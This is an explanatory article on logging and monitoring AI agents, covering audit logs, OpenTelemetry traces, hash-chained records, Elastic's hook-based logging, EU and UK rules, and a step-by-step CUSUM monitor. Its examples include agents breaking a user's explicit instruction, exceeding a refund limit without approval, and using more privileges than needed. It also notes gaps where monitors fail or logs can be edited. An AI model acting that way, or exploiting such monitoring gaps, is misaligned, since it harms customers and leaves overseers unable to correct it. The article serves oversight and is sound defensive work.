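# Using audit logs to detect and correct AI agent errors in real time

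## AI agents, their logs and three kinds of unexpected behaviour

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps and can act through software tools. For example, while a chatbot could explain a shop's refund policy to a customer, an agent can also look up the order, apply the policy and send the money. Companies now use agents to write code, answer customers, settle expense claims and query databases, and they record what the agents do. An operator who reads those records while the agent is still working may be able to notice a problem, find its cause and correct it before it does more damage.

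In an invented example, an online shop lets an agent handle refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent queries the order database and finds that the kettle cost 39 dollars. It fetches the shop's refund policy, asks the payment software to return 39 dollars to the customer's card, and writes the customer a short message. A *tool call* is a request to other software, and this example has three. A *step* is a turn in which the model reads its context (all the text in its input at that moment) and then writes text or calls a tool, and this example has four. A *run* is the whole attempt, from the customer's complaint to the agent's reply. The shop also requires a member of staff to approve any refund above 200 dollars.

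There are few firm figures on how many companies run agents or how closely they watch them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% reported a mature way of governing them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 74% of cases the builders relied mainly on people to judge the agent's work, and in 68% they let the agent take at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The answers date from 2025 and came largely through the researchers' own professional networks, so they reflect practice among early adopters, not all companies that use agents.

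Checking agents' work by hand gets harder as they do more. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 tools that agents can call. Over 16 months, the share of downloads that went to tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65%. People can ignore a wrong answer when they see it, but by the time they see a wrong payment, the money has already left the account.

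### Traces, decision logs and audit logs

"Log" is a loose word, and it covers at least three records that serve different readers.

A *trace* is the linked record of all steps in one run, in order, with inputs, outputs and times. Extra code in or around the agent writes it during the run. The type of each step, the name of the model and the record of which step triggered which have a fixed form. As Wang, Sun and colleagues point out, the rest is free text that differs from run to run, such as the customer's question or the model's messages, and ordinary log-searching software handles it badly. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now has conventions for agents that record each model call and each tool call as a "span", or one timed step of a trace. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of several agents that builds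 on this standard. Its engineers can link a wrong answer to the tool call or model call that produced it, but each agent writes its own log, so they have to join the logs before they can follow one request across agents.

The *decision log* is the part of a trace that records the information the agent had, the reason it gave and the choice it made. For the cracked kettle, it would contain the order record, the policy text, a statement that damaged goods qualify for a full refund, and the choice to pay 39 dollars. The reason usually comes from the model's *reasoning text*, the intermediate text it writes before it answers or acts. Determining whether that text matches what actually produced the choice is a separate, harder problem.

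An *audit log* is a lasting record, protected against alteration, of who or what took each action, when and with what permission. Its entry for the kettle refund might read: refund agent, 39 dollars, order 5512, 14:02, authority to refund up to 200 dollars. An accountant can use that entry years later without reading what the model wrote to itself, but an engineer who wants to know why the agent paid 39 dollars and not 93 needs the trace.

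A permanent log keeps evidence of errors that an agent later corrects. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, built a small order-processing environment in which every update to an order left a permanent audit record. An agent that had changed the wrong order could restore the correct final state, but it could not remove the entry for the wrong change. Someone who checked only the orders at the end of the day would have found nothing wrong.

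### What ordinary monitoring misses

Companies have monitored software for decades, mostly by tracking whether requests succeed, how long they take and how much computing power they use. A web service gives each reply a status code, where 200 means success and 400 or above means failure. When too many requests fail, the monitoring system alerts an engineer.

Existing methods work well for detecting some agent failures. Wang, Pei and colleagues give the log of a refund in which one agent checks the policy and another makes the payment. The first agent found the customer eligible but put its explanation in a field named "reason", where the payment software expected a "refund reason code". The payment software rejected the request with code 400 less than a second after the run began.

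The other two examples are more troubling. In the first, a patient asks a scheduling agent to move an appointment but to keep the old one until a new slot is certain. The agent cancels the appointment first, then looks for a new slot and finds none. In the second, an expenses agent reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the claim. Every step completes, but the agent has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, and the company pays for it. The software tools carried out the agents' requests in both cases, so status codes and response times stayed normal.

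Sometimes the tool is at fault but still reports success. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research databases through their APIs, the interfaces by which one program queries another. They sent each database a query with no filter, the same query with the correct filter, and then versions with a slightly wrong filter name that an agent might plausibly guess. Ten of the 15 silently ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with the success status 200. In the worst case, the count was 691 times too large. Including other silent faults, such as cutting a long list short without warning, 11 of the 15 databases had at least one.

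Agents mostly pass such numbers on. The same researchers built a test catalogue of 400 records, planted faults of this kind in its server and asked seven open-weight models to count the records that met two or three conditions. The models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the runs with a planted fault. When the catalogue worked, 84.9% of their answers were correct. Three versions of GPT-5.6, a stronger model, still gave wrong counts in an average of 70.2% of runs with a fault. Nothing in the reply itself revealed the fault, because a wrong count looks just like a right one.

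*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is the longest study of a live system, a personal-assistant agent that Wu runs with about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while 4,286 software tests and 827 other automatic checks raised no useful alarm. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one incident, a logging bug saved an error page (code 400) where a model later looked for news. The model wrote a confident industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the system sent it out as a routine digest. A person discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and finding it odd. Wu selected incidents that the automatic checks had missed, so we can infer little from this share about how many failures those checks catch overall. The data also come from one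 system with one human operator. Still, the incidents show that passing automatic checks can be weak evidence that fluent text is correct.

### Anomaly, error and violation

An operator who wants to do better has to decide what to look for, and "unexpected behaviour" runs together three different things.

An *anomaly* is behaviour that differs from what the agent normally does. An *error* is a result or action that is wrong for the task. A *violation* is an action that breaks a stated rule or exceeds a permission, whether or not it does harm. None of the three implies either of the others, as three runs of the refund agent show.

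In the first run, the manufacturer has recalled the kettle, and a member of staff tells the agent to refund all forty buyers on a list. The shop owes every buyer the money, and each payment is far below the limit. But a normal run contains only one refund, so forty within an hour look like a fault or a theft on a chart of payments.

Another customer orders two items for 84 dollars in total and returns one that cost 48. The agent mistakenly refunds the full 84 dollars. The run has the usual steps and tools, and the amount is unremarkable and well within what the agent is allowed to refund.

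The coat cost 230 dollars. The customer returned it on time and in good condition, and the agent refunded the full price, which the shop owed, without asking anyone. The amount was not unusual either, because until last month the limit was 300 dollars and the agent often made payments of this size. But the shop has since lowered the limit to 200 dollars, and the agent did not follow the new limit.

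| Run | Anomaly | Error | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty refunds in an hour after a recall | yes | no | no |
| 84 dollars paid where the shop owed 48 | no | yes | no |
| 230 dollars owed and paid, without the approval the limit requires | no | no | yes |

(Real runs can of course be two or three of these at once. A thief who talked the agent into forty refunds of 500 dollars each would tick every column.)

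Whether an error is also a violation depends partly on which rules the operator has written down. If the shop's policy said that no refund may exceed the price of the returned goods, the 84-dollar payment would break a rule as well as being wrong. Whether a violation leads to a bad outcome can depend on luck. The scheduling agent broke the patient's explicit instruction when it cancelled the old appointment. If a new slot had been free, the patient would have ended up with the right appointment, and anyone who checked only the outcome would have missed the violation.

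An experiment by Wang, Pei and colleagues measured how often an agent's final result fails to show whether its actions were safe. They ran 96 trials of tasks such as order processing, planted a bad decision in 72 of them, and scored each trial on whether it ended in the correct state and whether it avoided unsafe operations along the way. With nobody intervening, 24 trials avoided every unsafe operation but ended in the wrong state. When a repair followed only after a final check had reported failure, 95 of the 96 trials ended in the correct state, but 47 of those had included an unsafe operation before getting there. An operator who checked only the results would have passed those 47 trials. The researchers planted the faults, so the proportions are no guide to live systems.

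The literature does not use these terms consistently. Wang, Pei and colleagues define an anomaly as any event that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion, and they include breaches of security policy. By that definition the 84-dollar refund is an anomaly and the recall run is not, which is the reverse of the usage here. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says monitoring should detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The first two are close to errors and violations. An unsanctioned strategy is a course of action nobody approved, and in a log it might look like any of the three kinds or like nothing unusual. The meaning of a claim that a product "detects 90% of anomalies" therefore depends on what its makers counted as an anomaly.

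The distinction has a practical consequence: each kind needs its own standard of comparison.

An operator can identify an anomaly only by comparing a run with past behaviour, which requires earlier runs and some description of what they had in common. The recall run differs clearly from that description, but the 84-dollar refund does not, and more history would not help. If the agent has refunded order totals since its first day, the earlier runs contain the same error many times over, so the refund matches the agent's normal behaviour.

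To find an error, the operator must compare the result with the facts of the task, which for a refund means checking the price of the returned item in the order record. This is fairly easy, but it is much harder to check the database counts in the experiment by Dip and colleagues, where the agent asked for the counts because nobody had them at hand.

A check for violations compares the agent's action with a written rule. This can take very little computation, since it may need only the payment, the limit and a record of whether a member of staff approved. But the check covers only what has been written down, and the rule must be current. A check that still used the old limit of 300 dollars would not have flagged the coat.

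An absence of alerts from one kind of check is therefore very little evidence of what the other kinds would find. If a shop uses software that compares its agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour, a month without alerts shows that the agent is acting as it usually does, but not whether it pays the right amounts.

### The common failures

Most lists of the ways agents fail go back to MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They developed it by closely reading 150 traces, then applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Its 14 failure modes fall into three groups: faults in how the task or the agents' roles are set out, faults in how agents work with each other, and faults in checking the result. The modes include repeating a step, failing to ask for clarification,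 and ignoring what another agent has supplied.

MAST describes teams of agents, and not all of it applies to other designs. A shop with a single refund agent has little use for the group of failure modes about cooperation. Some modes do not apply to every team either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that three of them, including the loss of conversation history, apply only when agents share one process and have no counterpart when each agent keeps its own private context.

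A shorter list is more practical for monitoring a run in progress. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses six failures, some of which overlap with MAST. An agent may loop, looking up the same order repeatedly without making progress. It may run into repeated tool errors, as when a payment call fails and the agent keeps sending it. It may drift from its goal, so that a run that began with a refund ends with advice about kettles. It may invent a figure, such as a price that appears in no order record. It may take in corrupted input, such as a garbled reply or the wrong customer's file, and continue without addressing the problem. It may also stop silently, with no answer or error message.

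The first three tend to change the visible pattern of a run, so comparing it with past behaviour can help detect them. An invented price or a wrong file may leave the pattern unchanged, and can then be detected only by checking it against the facts of the task. How often each failure occurs depends heavily on the agent and its work. In Dubey's data, the models made something up only nine times in 175 runs without planted faults, though invention is perhaps the failure people most associate with language models.

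## What a log must record to serve as evidence

A check on an agent's work can use only recorded information. For example, the log entry "refund tool called, success" would not show that the agent had refunded $84 when the shop owed $48, because it includes neither the refund amount nor the price of the returned item. Before the run, the operator also has to choose what to record without knowing what will go wrong.

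### Where, what and how to log

Wang, Sun and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs from 2024 to August 2026 and compared ways of logging by their choices of where, what and how to log.

An operator can log whole runs, single calls, or messages between agents or systems. Run-level logging keeps the steps together and in order. Call-level logging records the input and output of each model or tool call. Message-level logging shows what one agent passed to another, which matters when, for example, one agent checks the refund policy and another issues the refund.

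The choice of what to log covers five kinds of information:

- the context, such as which agent was acting and what state the task was in
- the inputs and results of each operation
- measurements such as times, cost and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes)
- the model's reasoning text
- the permissions under which the agent acted

Most methods in the survey record individual calls well and connect them to a run, but they record reasoning text, permissions and the links between agents much less consistently. Wang, Sun and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that software can copy inputs and outputs as they pass, while someone has to expose the reasoning or attach the permission on purpose. A record at each end is also not enough to establish a link between agents. Suppose one agent's log shows a refund request and another's shows a payment of 84 dollars. If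 the shop made two hundred refunds that hour, the two entries do not establish that this payment answered that request.

The survey covers mainly research systems, so it is weak evidence about what commercial products record. But the gaps it describes would cause problems in any system. If the log omits the permission, nobody can later show that the 230-dollar coat refund broke the limit in force that day. Missing reasoning text is also hard to replace. Watson, one tool in the survey, uses a model to reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may help an engineer form a hypothesis, but it is a guess made afterwards and should not go into the log as if the agent had written it.

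### Logging inside the agent or at its boundary

Logging methods differ mainly in where the recording code sits. Most build it into the agent's own software, often as a wrapper, which is code around a function that records what goes in and what comes out. Wrappers have access to the full prompt, any reasoning text the model provider makes available, and the position of each call in the run, but they miss whatever happens outside the software they wrap. If the agent starts a script that uploads a file, the agent's log may show only that the script started. Built-in logging also needs new work for each framework (ready-made software for building agents). An engineer has to find places to attach the recording code, test it, and maintain it as the framework changes. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), this takes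 so much engineering time that the project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the result.

The alternative is to intercept the agent's traffic at a boundary, which may be the operating system or a gateway, a server that all tool calls have to pass through. AgentSight, another tool in the survey, uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel. It observes the agent's exchanges with the model and its effects on the computer from outside the agent's software. This approach is becoming easier to adopt. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF tool, which captures traces from running Linux programs without changes to their source code.

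A gateway in front of the payment software would record the 84 dollars even if the agent's own logging had crashed. But the gateway receives only a request to pay, so its log won't include the customer's message, the policy text or the reason for the amount. If the agent is handling ten customers at once, the log may not show which run the payment belongs to either. To link each payment to its run, the agent's software usually has to send an identifier with every request.

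Wang, Sun and colleagues found only a few methods that combine the two. An operator who can keep both logs gets more detail and can also check one against the other, because separate programs write them. For example, if the gateway recorded 40 refunds and the agent's log contains 39, an entry is missing.

### Traces, spans and the OpenTelemetry conventions

The trace of the cracked-kettle run would contain eight spans, or timed operations: one for the whole run, four for the model's turns and three for the tool calls. Each span has the trace identifier shared by all eight, its own span identifier and the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. Only the span for the whole run has no parent. Software can use the parent identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree.

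The tree can extend into other systems. When the agent's software calls the payment software, it can send the trace identifier and the current span identifier with the request. The payment software then records its own work as a child of that span. If either side drops the identifiers, the work is recorded as two traces, and an engineer can match them only by guessing from the times.

Parent identifiers record which operation started another, but not which information led to a choice. The refund call's parent is the run, although the amount came from the order lookup two turns earlier.

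OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI give these records common field names, so that one program can search logs from many agents. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as of April 2026, required only the type of operation, plus an error type if the call failed. It recommended the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result were optional because they may contain sensitive information. With these defaults, refunds of $48 and $84 would leave records that differ only in their identifiers and times, so an operator could find slow or failed calls but could not detect a wrong amount.

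The same document tells software makers not to capture prompts and model outputs unless the user asks for this. For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the span, so that the operator can restrict access to the text separately.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's identity and version, the conversation, the name of the model the software requested, and the name of the model that responded. The two model names can differ, since a request for "gpt-4" might get its answer from "gpt-4-0613". A provider can also change the model behind a general name without any change by the operator. The listed fields for a tool call don't include the tool's version or the agent's permission, so an operator has to add both.

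The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists additions or changes for AI in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One change renamed the field for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. A saved search for the old name would miss records from updated software without giving an error. Software that used version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep its old format by default, so a company could easily have both formats in one database. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the project has since moved the conventions to a separate repository. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release there by 21 August.

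Even a settled standard would leave some work to the operator. Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that records with the same structure can have different meanings. For example, two payment tools might both fill a field called "amount", one in dollars and the other in cents.

### One refund written out in full

The invented record below describes the call that paid 84 dollars. It includes much more than the OpenTelemetry defaults. The right-hand column lists questions that someone may have to answer weeks later.

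| Field | Entry | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 7c1e40 | Which run does this call belong to? |
| Span and parent | s7, started by s1 | Which operation started the call? |
| Start and end | 9 November 2026, 10:31:04.12 to 10:31:04.87 UTC | What had already happened by then, and was the call slow? |
| Agent and version | refund-agent 3.2 | Which agent paid, and had its code just changed? |
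| Acting for | customer case 20771 | Whose request led to the payment? |
| Model requested, model that replied | model-a, model-a-2026-10-20 | Had the provider changed the model? |
| Prompt version | refund-instructions 14 | Which standing instructions did the model have? |
| Tool and version | payments.refund 2.3 | Had the payment tool changed? |
| Inputs | order 6120, 84.00 USD, code RETURN | What exactly did the agent request? |
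| Material read | stored copies of the order record and the returns note | What information did the agent have? |
| Reason given | "Item returned in good condition, refund order total" | How did the model explain the amount? |
| Rule and permission | limit 200 USD, rule version 6, no approval needed | Was the agent allowed to make this payment? |
| Result | accepted, status 200, refund R-8832 | Did the money leave, and which payment is it? |
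| Tokens used so far in the run | 6,480 | Was the run longer or costlier than usual? |
| Previous hash, own hash | 91ab…, e04f… | Has anyone altered the record since? |

An investigator can find the error by comparing the agent's request with the material the agent read. The returns note lists one item, the order record gives its price as 48 dollars, and the agent requested 84. This comparison works only because the log kept copies of the note and the record. A reference to "order 6120" would lead to the current version of the order, which staff may have edited since the agent read it.

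The permission entry records the limit and the version of the rule. An entry that read "permitted: yes" would be much weaker evidence, because software still applying an outdated limit would write the same thing. If the payment gateway enforces the limit, an entry written by the gateway is evidence of what it enforced, while one written by the agent may only repeat what was in its prompt.

The three version fields and the model names let engineers compare runs before and after a change, which is often the quickest way to find the cause of an error. The reason field is less useful because it records the explanation the model wrote, which may not be what produced the choice.

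### Elastic's 13 million events

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a logging system on a much larger scale. Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, had given hundreds of its developers an AI agent that could run commands and edit files on their laptops. It then realised it had no record of what the agents did. The agent was part of Cursor, a coding tool that can start an outside program at set points, called hooks, such as before a command runs or after a file changes. Elastic's security staff wrote a script of about 280 lines that Cursor runs at each hook. The script records the time, user, computer, model, tool, and command or file path as one line in a file. Another program, already installed on each computer, sends the lines to a central database.

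In the first two months after a rollout in May, the system recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. The number of tool calls must be smaller, since a single command triggers one hook before it runs and another afterwards. File reads outnumbered commands by about four to one, although staff had expected agents mostly to run commands. The agents also connected to more than 300 different tool servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. Before the rollout, Elastic's list of these servers had depended on what people remembered to mention.

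The script was simple, and most of the trouble came from getting it to run and making its output usable. Cursor splits the path to a script at each space, so a script in a folder with a space in its name never ran, and no error appeared. Cursor also reads its hook settings only when it starts, so the deployment software reported success on every machine, but no data arrived until developers restarted Cursor. The first log format stored each event largely as Cursor supplied it. This kept all the data, but the command's position varied with the kind of event, which made the log hard to search. Elastic's staff rewrote the script to copy the tool, command and file path into fixed fields, and kept the original event as a fallback.

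Elastic also had to decide what should happen when logging fails. For some hooks, Cursor waits for the script's permission before the agent may act. Elastic's script grants permission before it does anything else, so a fault loses a log entry but does not hold up the developer. This is reasonable for a coding assistant, and Elastic reports the risk. A shop might instead hold refunds above a certain size until they are logged, because a delayed payment does less harm than an unrecorded one.

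The log is good evidence of what an agent did but poor evidence of why, because Elastic deliberately left out prompts, model responses and file contents. An investigator could establish that an agent on a certain laptop opened a file of passwords at 14:02, but not whether the developer had asked for that or hostile text on a web page had steered the agent. Developers with administrator rights can also remove the hooks, and on a Mac they can edit the log file before the computer sends it. In response, Elastic treats it as a warning sign when a computer stays active but its events stop.

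### How a chain of hashes exposes alteration

Copying records quickly to a place the agent and its users cannot reach removes most chances to edit them. The people who run the central database can still edit the records, but a chain of hashes lets an outsider detect their changes.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same hash.

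In a chained log, the software computes each record's hash from the record together with the previous record's hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the text of record n, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two texts. Each hash therefore depends on all earlier records. Suppose record 600 in a 1,000-record log is the payment of 84 dollars, and an employee wants to change the amount to 48.

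1. The employee changes the amount. Anyone who recomputes the hash of record 600 now gets a different value from the stored one.
2. The employee replaces the stored hash of record 600. Now record 601 fails the check, because its hash was computed with the old value.
3. The employee recomputes every hash from 601 to 1,000. The chain is consistent again, but the last hash has changed.
4. An auditor who kept a copy of the original last hash compares the two and finds that they differ. Someone has altered the first 1,000 records.

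Deleting, inserting or reordering records among the first 1,000 has the same effect. Without the auditor's copy of the hash, whoever controls the log can rebuild the whole chain, and the result will pass every internal check. Even with that copy, if the operator sends the latest hash to the auditor only once a day, an employee has up to a day to rewrite the newest records unnoticed.

A valid chain proves that the records have not changed since the auditor's copy, but not that they were true when the software wrote them. If a faulty wrapper recorded 48 dollars while the payment tool sent 84, the chain would preserve the wrong figure. It would likewise preserve the misleading success code from the research databases that ignored a misnamed filter.

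A chain also cannot prove that the log is complete. If no software recorded a call, the records before and after it still link correctly. If Elastic had chained its logs, the machines still waiting for a restart would have passed verification with no records at all. An operator can look for omissions by comparing the log with a record that someone else keeps. This is fairly easy for refunds, because the bank's statement lists every payment, but there may be no outside record for an agent that only reads files.

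### Privacy, redaction and retention

A log that records enough to settle disputes also records a great deal about people. The refund agent's traces would contain names, addresses, complaints and perhaps a mention of an illness, and a coding agent's log shows in detail how a particular engineer works.

Elastic collected only what it called metadata and let only the small team that runs the system access it. Before the rollout, it told staff what it would collect, who could search it and why, and it reports no objections to the idea itself. Metadata can still be sensitive, because people sometimes type passwords into commands, and a script that logs those commands also records the passwords.

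Redaction removes or replaces sensitive text, preferably before the software writes the record, but it can easily destroy evidence. If the shop blanks out every customer's name, nobody can see that ten refunds went to the same person. A better method is to replace each name with a code that stays the same for that person, and to store the key separately under tighter access. Amounts, item numbers and rule versions rarely identify anyone on their own, and most checks depend on them.

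A customer may have a right to have personal data erased, but removing the text from a chained record breaks the hash chain. The usual solution is to store the text separately and put only its hash in the chained record, so the shop can delete the text without breaking the chain. However, a short text such as a phone number is easy to recover from its hash by trying every possible number. To prevent this, the software should add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and the shop should delete that value along with the text.

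How long to keep a log depends on how long errors take to surface. Elastic's script deletes the copies on each laptop after 30 days and then relies on the central database. In Wu's personal-assistant system, the longest silent failure lasted 60 days, so a log kept for only 30 days would have lost the entries from when the failure began. Different records can be kept for different periods: a shop might keep full traces for several months and the much shorter audit log for as long as it keeps its accounts.

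### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess whether a person can repay a loan. A shop's refund agent would not normally be classed as high-risk.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article specifies fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not require a hash chain.

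Under Article 19, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must keep the logs under its own control on the same terms. It must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform them immediately. Both articles cover only the logs that each company controls. When a company rents an agent, the provider may hold the model's records while the company holds only the records of its own tools, so a company that needs both should settle access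 in the contract.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

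The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published its expectations for agents on 24 November 2026. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) adds that the legal obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the FCA also said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. In the same month, the FCA, the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation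 Authority published practices for dealing with faster AI-assisted cyber attacks, which Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes as non-binding.

The permission field is probably the most useful one in the log for a manager accountable for an agent's payments. To show that the agent stayed within its limits, the firm needs a record of the limit in force at the time of each payment, preferably written by the software that enforced it.

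## Monitors that learn from past runs

A shop that has logged its refund agent for a month can work out that an ordinary run takes, perhaps, three tool calls, 6,000 tokens and 20 seconds. A statistical description of healthy runs like this is called a *baseline*. A *monitor* is any program that reads the log and scores or flags runs, and many monitors do this by measuring how far a new run departs from a baseline. Nobody has to list in advance what could go wrong, but the anomalies these monitors find may not be errors.

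The simplest baselines are averages. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* advises operators to collect two to four weeks of data before setting any threshold, since a shorter history leads to false alarms. It then recommends a warning when a figure lies two standard deviations from its average, and treats three as critical. (The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average.) It also suggests starting limits, such as five times the average number of tokens in a session or three times the normal rate of tool calls. Such limits will stop an agent that loops for an hour, but they will miss one that goes wrong at step five and finishes at step twelve, because its totals never get large.

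Catching that agent requires a monitor that scores each step as it happens. Only four of the nine anomaly detectors that Wang, Sun and colleagues reviewed can give a result while the run is still going. Of the nine, two learn what is normal from earlier runs, one looks for a fixed pattern (repetition), and six have a language model read the trace.

### Scoring a step by how predictable it was

Dubey describes a monitor that works step by step and learns only from healthy runs. It relies on the idea that if a program can predict a healthy agent's next step fairly well, a step it predicts badly is a sign of trouble.

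The software first turns each step into 43 numbers. A fixed formula produces 32 of them by counting three-character sequences in the text, so similar wording gives similar numbers. Four describe how uncertain the model was about its own words. The other seven record the type of action, the time it took, the length of the output and whether an error occurred.

A small neural network then predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Dubey uses an echo-state network, in which the internal connections are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a prediction. Training takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 for a more conventional network, which matters because operators have to retrain these monitors often.

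When the actual step arrives, the software compares it with the prediction. It divides each error by that error's usual size in healthy runs, squares the results and takes the largest as the step's *surprise*. It then converts the surprise to a standard score called z, which is 0 for an average healthy step and 1 for a step one standard deviation more surprising.

### The running sum

One surprising step means little, because healthy agents do odd things too. So the monitor adds the scores up as the run proceeds, with a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, now known as CUSUM:

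S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

S(t) is the running sum after step t, starting from zero, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every step. The sum falls when a step is less surprising than k, though never below zero, and climbs if surprising steps keep coming. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

Suppose the refund agent looks up an order and reads the policy as usual, then keeps looking up the same order in slightly different ways. The scores below are invented, with k = 0.5 and a threshold of 4.

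| Step | z | Previous sum + z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.9 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 3.0 + 1.7 − 0.5 | 4.2 |

The alarm comes at step six, although no single step looks extreme. The highest score, 1.7, is below even the AWS warning level of 2. Lowering the single-step limit to 1.7 wouldn't help much. If healthy scores followed a bell curve, about one healthy step in 22 would reach 1.7, so a healthy run of ten steps would have more than a one in three chance of setting off the alarm. The running sum raises the alarm because four scores in a row are high, which is much rarer in a healthy run.

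The value of k determines what size of shift the monitor detects best. According to the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best value is half the shift the operator wants to detect. The common default of 0.5 therefore suits a lasting shift of one standard deviation. With a smaller k, the monitor is better at detecting smaller shifts but slower to react to large ones.

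Dubey keeps a separate sum for each of three groups of numbers (text, uncertainty and action) and uses the highest. An average over all 43 numbers would hide a change confined to the four uncertainty numbers. In Dubey's simulations, keeping separate sums mattered more than the choice of network. A conventional network did better than the echo-state network once it used the same sums.

The software also uses healthy runs to set the threshold. It replays some that it did not train on, records the highest sum each one reaches, and picks a threshold that only a chosen share of them exceeds, such as 5%. This method needs no failed runs, so it suits a new agent whose failures are still unknown. But a small set of runs gives only a rough threshold. Dubey treats 15 healthy runs as the minimum for a baseline. If a team has 15 and sets the threshold at the highest sum among them, the next healthy run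 has a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of exceeding it. To lower that chance to 1% in the same way, the team would need 99 runs.

### Behaviour is easier to catch than content

Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, and 770 of the runs used real tools. The agents ran on three small open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025. All four are much weaker than the models companies can use now. For the main tests, Dubey planted the faults, for example by giving the agent the wrong document, and so knew the step where the trouble began.

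The table gives the detection rate, the share of failed runs that the monitor flagged, across nine datasets. Not every dataset contains every fault.

| Planted fault | Detection rate, from worst dataset to best |
|---|---|
| Looping | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| Repeated tool errors | 0.17 to 1.00 |
| Abrupt drift from the goal | 0.66 to 0.86 in four of five datasets |
| Garbled tool reply | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Wrong document | 0.00 to 0.20 |

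The ranges are wide, and the low end for repeated tool errors is slightly misleading, since the rate was at least 0.55 in seven of the nine datasets. Overall, the monitor detects strange behavior by an agent fairly well but is poor at detecting when the agent is working from the wrong material.

This follows from what the 43 numbers measure. An agent in a loop keeps repeating the same type of action and nearly the same text, perhaps with errors, so the running sum grows. An agent with the wrong document does nothing unusual. The document has an ordinary length and arrives without an error, and the agent summarises it as usual. Its text differs from that of earlier documents, as the right document's text would.

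The same split appeared in ATBench, a public collection of safety-labeled agent runs that Dubey had no part in making. The monitor flagged 51% of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it needed, but only 4% of those in which the fault was inaccurate information.

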